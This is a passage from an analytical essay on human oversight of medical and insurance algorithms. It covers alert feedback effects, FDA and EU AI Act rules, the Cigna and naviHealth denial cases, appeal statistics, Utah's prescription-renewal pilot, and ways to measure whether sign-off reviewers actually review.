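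Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who deteriorate. Its positive predictive value is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. Clinicians act on the flags and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The records show 10 deteriorations among the 100 flagged patients and 10 among the rest, so the positive predictive value appears to be 10% and the sensitivity 50%.

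When clinicians act on a model's warnings and prevent the harm it predicted, its predictions appear to be wrong. A committee might therefore retire the model, or have it retrained on the new records, and it would then learn that the patients it used to flag are safe.

With sepsis, alerts can also have the opposite effect, making a model look more accurate than it is. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts patients as having a suspected infection if they received a fluid culture, such as a blood culture, and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a physician to order both can therefore help create the diagnosis that seems to confirm it. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They were somewhat reassured that the number of sepsis cases did not change noticeably after the new version went live, though all four health systems had already been using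 alerts from the old one.

Running the model silently avoids both problems, because clinicians can't react to scores they don't see. Once a tool is live, a hospital could withhold its alerts for a random group of patients and compare outcomes. This would be hard to justify for an alert with proven benefits, but not for one whose value nobody has established.

### When slow review is safer

A committee can also act too quickly. If a tool's error rate is steady at 2%, reviewers who do 20 audits a month will find two or more errors in about 6% of months by chance. A hospital that audited fifty tools this way and adjusted each one after two errors would make about three needless changes a month. Each change restarts the audit and may introduce a new fault, as the unfinished edit to the Brigham's lead alert did.

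Time spent on testing can therefore protect patients even while a known fault continues. Let T be the number of days that testing takes and h the number of errors a day that reach patients in the meantime. Suppose an untested repair has a chance b of introducing a new fault, which testing reduces to c, and that a new fault would run for L days with g errors a day. Testing is worthwhile when

(b − c) × L × g > T × h

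In the previous section's example, four uncaught errors a day reached patients for 180 days. If a new fault introduced by the repair would be just as bad, and three days of testing reduce its probability from 10% to 2%, testing prevents about 58 errors on average, while 12 more reach patients during those three days. If the tested repair then waits 30 days for a meeting, another 120 errors reach patients and the hospital learns nothing more about the repair. If staff can safely switch the tool off while they work on it, h falls to zero and they can test for longer.

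Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, made good use of a delay when it was considering the second Epic model. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient without showing clinicians the results. Dutta and colleagues found no drift in its accuracy from week to week. At a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases, only 11% of the encounters the model flagged involved sepsis. The hospitals learned how many false alarms to expect before any alerts interrupted clinicians. However, if the alerts would have saved lives, patients went without that benefit during those months.

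UC Davis Health in California piloted a wearable sensor called BioButton on a cancer ward for about a year while keeping its existing monitors running, Scientific American reports. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage. A nurse on the ward said staff had identified the sickest patients much faster than the device did.

The table sorts the main delays by what happens while patients wait.

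| Delay | What happens meanwhile | Does it protect patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running before launch | Staff compare scores with outcomes, and clinicians see no alerts | Yes, but at the cost of any benefit the tool would bring |
| Pilot on one ward | Staff learn from a small number of patients | Yes, if someone studies the results |
| Testing a repair | Staff look for new faults | Yes, while the tests are still likely to find some |
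| Waiting for the next meeting | Nobody learns anything | No |
| Auditing a live tool at 20 cases a month | Evidence builds up very slowly | No, extra reviewers would give the same answer sooner |
| Waiting for ten-year outcomes | Patients receive care based on an incomplete test | No, but nobody can avoid it |

When outcomes take ten years to measure, a hospital can at least check earlier signs, such as whether its software gives the same score as a trusted calculator. It is easier to change the practice of making every decision at a meeting. A hospital can let a staff member on duty suspend a tool when a control chart crosses its limit or several clinicians report the same fault, and leave the permanent repair to the committee. The look-back review can begin while the committee deliberates.

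## Does a required human sign-off amount to review?

Committees can take months to judge a tool, so lawmakers and regulators rely on the person who approves each recommendation. A sign-off records that this person agreed, but it amounts to review only if they compared the recommendation with the patient's case and were prepared to reject it. A regulator can easily check a form for a signature, but finding out what the signer did beforehand takes much more work.

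### The FDA's test

American law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must offer recommendations that support a clinician's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In guidance issued on 29 January, the FDA (2026) explains how it interprets these criteria and lists drug interaction warnings and preventive care reminders among the functions that can qualify.

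The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it did in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out missing or unexpected patient data. Developers may satisfy the law in another way.

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It similarly distinguishes advice on chronic back pain from advice on back pain after an injury. Covington's *5 Key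 Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency previously placed this limit under the third criterion and still has not defined "time critical".

The FDA is right that a physician without time to check advice is a poor safeguard. But it responds by regulating the software, which may still send its advice to the same hurried physician. For less urgent software, the FDA's test depends on what the developer intends and discloses. A drug warning that cites its source can pass even if physicians dismiss it in under three seconds, as they mostly did in Singapore. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but it does not ask hospitals to show that users actually review it.

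### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes a more direct duty on developers of systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires them to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

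Awareness may not be enough, since physicians in the Pakistani trial followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but Article 14 has no such requirement for a cancer diagnosis.

It also leaves open how an inspector would decide whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well people oversee a system. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that a hospital has named a reviewer and installed a stop button, but needs an experiment to find out whether the reviewer would use the button.

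These duties do not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and pricing in health insurance. For AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought a diagnostic tool in early 2028 and never changed it could therefore use it indefinitely without Article 14 applying.

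The AI Act's high-risk requirements may stop applying to medical devices altogether. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Commission has proposed moving the devices to a part of Annex I where these requirements do not apply automatically. The Commission would have to restore particular requirements through later legislation. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing overlapping requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The concern is reasonable because nobody yet knows which requirements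 the later rules would restore, although the group's members would gain work from stricter testing.

### 1.2 seconds per denial

When volume is extreme, a required sign-off can involve almost no review, as a case from health insurance shows. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* on PxDx, a system that compared the code for a test or procedure with the codes for the patient's diagnosis. If the pairing was not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, a company doctor could deny payment without opening the patient's file. They reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 denials took about ten seconds.

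At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a doctor needed even two minutes to open each file and read the relevant page, the same denials would have taken 10,000 hours.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine tests, did not use AI, and didn't deny anyone care because it was applied after treatment. These replies are partly persuasive. Software compares two codes well, and a doctor who repeated the comparison by hand would add little. But a patient who has already had the test may still face the bill, and the codes can't show an unusual reason for ordering it. If no doctor needs to look for such reasons, Cigna could defend the denials as automated decisions, but it would be harder to defend them as decisions by a doctor.

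Patients sued Cigna in California over the practice, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. That ruling did not establish that the allegations were true.

### naviHealth and care after hospital

In a second dispute, staff allegedly had little freedom to reject a program's predictions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the program, nH Predict, to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65.

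In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it used the program in place of doctors' judgement to end payment too early. On the same day, Ross and Herman reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 17 days, that is about four hours, so an employee under such a target is formally allowed to disagree with the prediction but can hardly ever do so.

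UnitedHealth said that nH Predict served as a guide to what care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. Both claims depend on documents in which the insurer told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. He also excused the families from completing Medicare's appeals process before suing. The court had not yet decided whether the software had replaced those clinicians.

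The majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used insurers' records to examine the same kind of care. Their report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. That year, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each denied such requests about three times as often as requests overall, and Humana more than 16 times as often. The staff linked the increase to the insurers' growing use of automation.

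UnitedHealthcare replied that the report misrepresented its practices and ignored Medicare's demand for closer scrutiny of post-acute care. The figures alone can't resolve this dispute, because insurers relaxed some approval requirements early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 rate unusually low, and a rise in denials does not show how many were wrong. The figures do show that denials can double in two years, so it is important to know whether the time available to review them increased as much.

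### What appeals reveal

A patient can appeal a denial, but appeals can be slow. A Medicare Advantage insurer normally has 30 days to reconsider a refusal to cover a service the patient hasn't yet received, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm the patient. If it refuses again, the case goes to an outside reviewer, followed by up to three more levels of appeal, the last in federal court. Appeals are faster when an insurer ends coverage of a nursing home stay, but the patient or a relative has to file almost immediately, often while the patient is ill.

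KFF, a health policy research organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

It is tempting to conclude that about four in five denials were wrong. But people don't appeal at random. They are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a lot to lose or a doctor willing to help. Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, o the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of the remaining denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal corrected an error, and no unsuccessful one should have succeeded, the error rate is

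a·o + (1 − a)·u

In KFF's figures, 9.6% of denials were appealed and overturned. The error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 9.6%, if none of the unappealed denials were wrong, to 97.9%, if all of them were. The overturn rate therefore doesn't show whether an insurer is careful or careless.

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed denials that the company reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Together, these figures would establish errors in about 0.18% of denials and leave almost all the others unexamined.

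A successful appeal does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing test result with the appeal, so the denial was correct based on the original file. An insurer may also uphold a denial that was wrong.

Estimating the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Reviewers examined 250 requests for advance approval that 15 large insurers denied during one week in June 2019. They judged that 13% of the requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

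If 13% of denials had also been wrong in 2023, the error rate among unappealed denials would have been about 4%, far below the 81.7% of appealed denials that insurers reversed. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different years and use different standards. But a 13% error rate across 3.2 million denials would still mean that plans wrongly refused coverage more than 400,000 times.

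### Rules against automated denials

Federal rules already require more than a signature from Medicare Advantage insurers. Since 2024, these insurers have had to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances. Before an insurer denies a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable professional with relevant expertise must review it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that insurers may use an algorithm to assist with decisions but may not end a patient's care based only on its prediction. From 2026, insurers must also answer standard requests within seven days and give a specific reason for each denial.

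California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar limits to many private health plans. An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or a health professional competent in the clinical issue must make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The tool must not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

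Neither set of rules requires a minimum time per case or limits the number of denials per reviewer, so an insurer could have a physician confirm the software's denials one after another and claim to comply. The requirement to consider individual circumstances gives regulators a better basis for objecting, because they can ask what the physician looked at in the patient's record. To enforce it, they need logs that show whether the physician opened the record.

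These rules restrict automated refusals and mostly leave automated approvals alone. That makes sense for patients, since a wrongful refusal can deprive them of treatment, while a wrongful approval usually costs the insurer money. It also reduces the reviewers' workload. If software approves 450 of 500 daily requests, a physician can spend the day on the remaining 50 instead of rushing through most of the 500.

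### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026 CMS began testing AI-assisted advance approval in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required advance approval. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It applies to services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Technology companies review the requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. A provider can skip the request, but the claim is then reviewed before Medicare pays it.

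CMS pays the companies a share of the savings from their reviews, adjusted for quality measures, so the company that employs the reviewing clinician has a reason to want refusals. CMS can withhold payment from a company that performs badly or remove it, and providers may resubmit a refused request as often as they like. Those protections work only if providers have time to resubmit and CMS looks at the requests they abandon.

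Early figures on spending can't show whether the clinicians review the software's advice well, because spending will fall whether reviewers stop useless operations or patients give up on useful ones. Decision times are ambiguous too, since a company can meet a deadline either by working quickly or by skipping the review. The most informative evidence would come from independently reviewing a random sample of refusals and approvals, counting the patients who never received a refused service, and finding out what happened to them. CMS could also compare the six states with similar states outside the model to help separate the model's effects from wider changes in medical practice.

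### Should clinicians be the safeguard?

Several critics think that better-written duties would not solve the problem. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that people are unreliable at watching for AI errors, and propose ways to design systems that help them do it. The experiments on wrong advice support their doubts, but also show that clinicians catch many errors, particularly glaring ones.

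Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, object that requiring doctors to sign off on an AI tool's output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In their example, a specialist judges from an ultrasound that a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If the specialist accepts the tool's answer, the patient could receive needless and possibly harmful treatment. If the specialist overrides it, they have to write a justification and reassure the patient, and they may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right.

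In an invented example, a specialist sees 100 such nodules, three of which are cancer. If the specialist always accepts the tool's answer, 97 patients have unnecessary biopsies, but few of them will sue. Overriding the tool every time avoids those biopsies but delays three cancer diagnoses, each of which could lead to a lawsuit. Accepting is therefore legally safer for the specialist, even when most of the flags are false. A hospital that wanted clinicians to disagree honestly with the software would have to protect those who record a reasonable ground for overriding it.

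The law has not settled who should be held responsible for harm. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, lists three possibilities: the clinician who accepted a recommendation without enough scrutiny, the developer who released an overconfident model, and the institution that installed it without safeguards. More than one may be at fault. For example, if a hospital gives a physician ten seconds per case, it seems unfair to blame only the physician for not spending five minutes.

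Gitau nevertheless defends keeping authority and accountability with the clinical expert. Software may lack facts that a clinician can learn by talking to the patient, such as whether the patient would accept surgery or can get to a distant clinic for follow-up. A patient can also question a clinician about a decision and ask them to change it. Gitau thinks human involvement is worthwhile only if it remains active. He recommends showing how confident the software is, making disagreement easy, auditing errors, and maintaining experts' skills. He also wants clinicians to explicitly confirm recommendations before they enter the record, but clinicians could end up clicking to confirm without reviewing them.

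The diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, shows why a reviewer's skill matters. Specialists diagnose it partly by counting plasma cells in bone marrow, and they often disagree about borderline cells. Hospitals want software to do the counting because specialists are scarce. If specialists stop counting, their skill may fade, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Their sign-off would then protect patients less each year, even though the paperwork would look the same.

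The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate medical AI. For now, he would give them limited, clearly defined roles, with training and institutional support. In the long run, he wants regulators to test whether systems work safely with little clinical oversight, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. He argues that such systems could bring medical expertise to places with few clinicians.

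If a rural clinic has no specialist, a rule that a specialist must approve every result may leave patients with no result. This is a serious challenge to defenders of universal review. Price also objects that many small hospitals cannot afford local oversight. His alternative, random audits, has a similar weakness because audits also need staff, and many hospitals already struggle to monitor their models.

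Much of the disagreement comes from treating review as a single task. Clinicians can add information missing from the record, but they are poorly placed to check a calculation over hundreds of variables. In a limited role of the kind Price recommends, the clinician could confirm the facts and the patient's preferences, while people who test the calculation on many cases would be responsible for its accuracy. The clinician's duty would then match what they can do at the bedside, and it would be clearer who had failed if something went wrong.

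Testing a system without a clinician would be useful even if a clinician will always be present, because a developer who assumes that physicians will catch errors has less reason to fix them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is trying to withdraw case-by-case review for one narrow task, renewing prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software handles these renewals. The pilot covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. Patients answer questions online, and the software either renews the prescription or refers them to a physician. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for such trials.

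Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the software can renew prescriptions in that class without a physician approving each one, but it must still refer uncertain cases. Renewals are a sensible place to start because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually taken it before. They also get little attention in ordinary practice, where a physician may approve a long list of them between appointments.

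The 250 cases can rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If reviewers find no errors among n cases, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is approximately

3 ÷ n

For 250 cases, this is 1.2%. A program that made a dangerous mistake in one renewal in 500 would have about a 61% chance of making none in all 250. It could then make about 200 such mistakes in its next 100,000 renewals.

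The calculation also assumes that the physicians recognise every error. If they catch only 70%, finding none in 250 cases is equivalent to finding none in a perfect review of 175, and the upper limit rises to about 1.7%. The physicians may be more careful than usual because they know they are testing the software. They may still miss an error if the patient's account is incomplete. Someone whose kidneys have deteriorated since the last blood test may truthfully report feeling well, and both the software and the physician would renew a dose that has become too high.

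Referring uncertain cases to a physician protects patients only when the software flags them as uncertain. If it wrongly classes a renewal as routine, no physician will see it unless someone samples the routine cases too. The pilot would be safer if physicians continued to check a random share of the renewals in every class, and if the state compared patients' later hospital visits with those of similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions. Checking 5% of 100,000 renewals would mean 5,000 reviews, which would provide much stronger evidence than the first 250.

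### Measuring whether people review

A hospital, insurer or regulator can look for real review in what reviewers do. Time per case is the easiest measure. Suppose that a reviewer needs at least m seconds to read the relevant material and spends an average of t seconds per case. Even if they spent no time at all on the cases they didn't read, the share they could have read is at most

t ÷ m

If a proper reading takes at least two minutes, Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per file means reviewers could have properly read no more than 1% of the files. A long average is weaker evidence of careful review, because a reviewer may leave a case open while doing something else. The minimum reading time depends on the task, since a company doctor who has never met the patient needs longer than a physician who has just examined them.

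The refusal rate is the share of the software's recommendations that a reviewer rejects. If it is zero over thousands of cases, either the software is almost perfect or nobody is checking it. Other values are harder to interpret. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer refuses, and w the share of right ones that the reviewer refuses. The refusal rate is

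e·c + (1 − e)·w

Suppose 4% of recommendations are wrong. A perfect reviewer refuses exactly those, for a refusal rate of 4%. A reviewer who refuses every 25th case without reading it has the same rate but catches only 4% of the errors. If managers set a target for refusals, the second reviewer can meet it as easily as the first. A low target, like the alleged limit at naviHealth, is worse because it discourages reviewers from acting on errors they notice.

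Testing reviewers on known errors measures c directly. Airport security staff already take such tests. Software adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. An insurer could remove the names from past denials that were wrong based on the original file and return them to the reviewers' queue as new recommendations. A hospital could do the same with fictitious patients, provided it blocks any resulting orders. Both should also include sound recommendations to measure w, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

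The test needs enough cases to judge individual reviewers fairly. If a reviewer catches 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%. Pooling ten reviewers with the same result narrows it to about 65% to 75%, which is precise enough to judge the review process but not any individual reviewer. The planted errors should also be rare and varied, because reviewers who expect one every hour will check more carefully than usual. If they still miss a third of the serious ones, the organisation can give them fewer cases or better information, or stop treating their sign-off as a safeguard.
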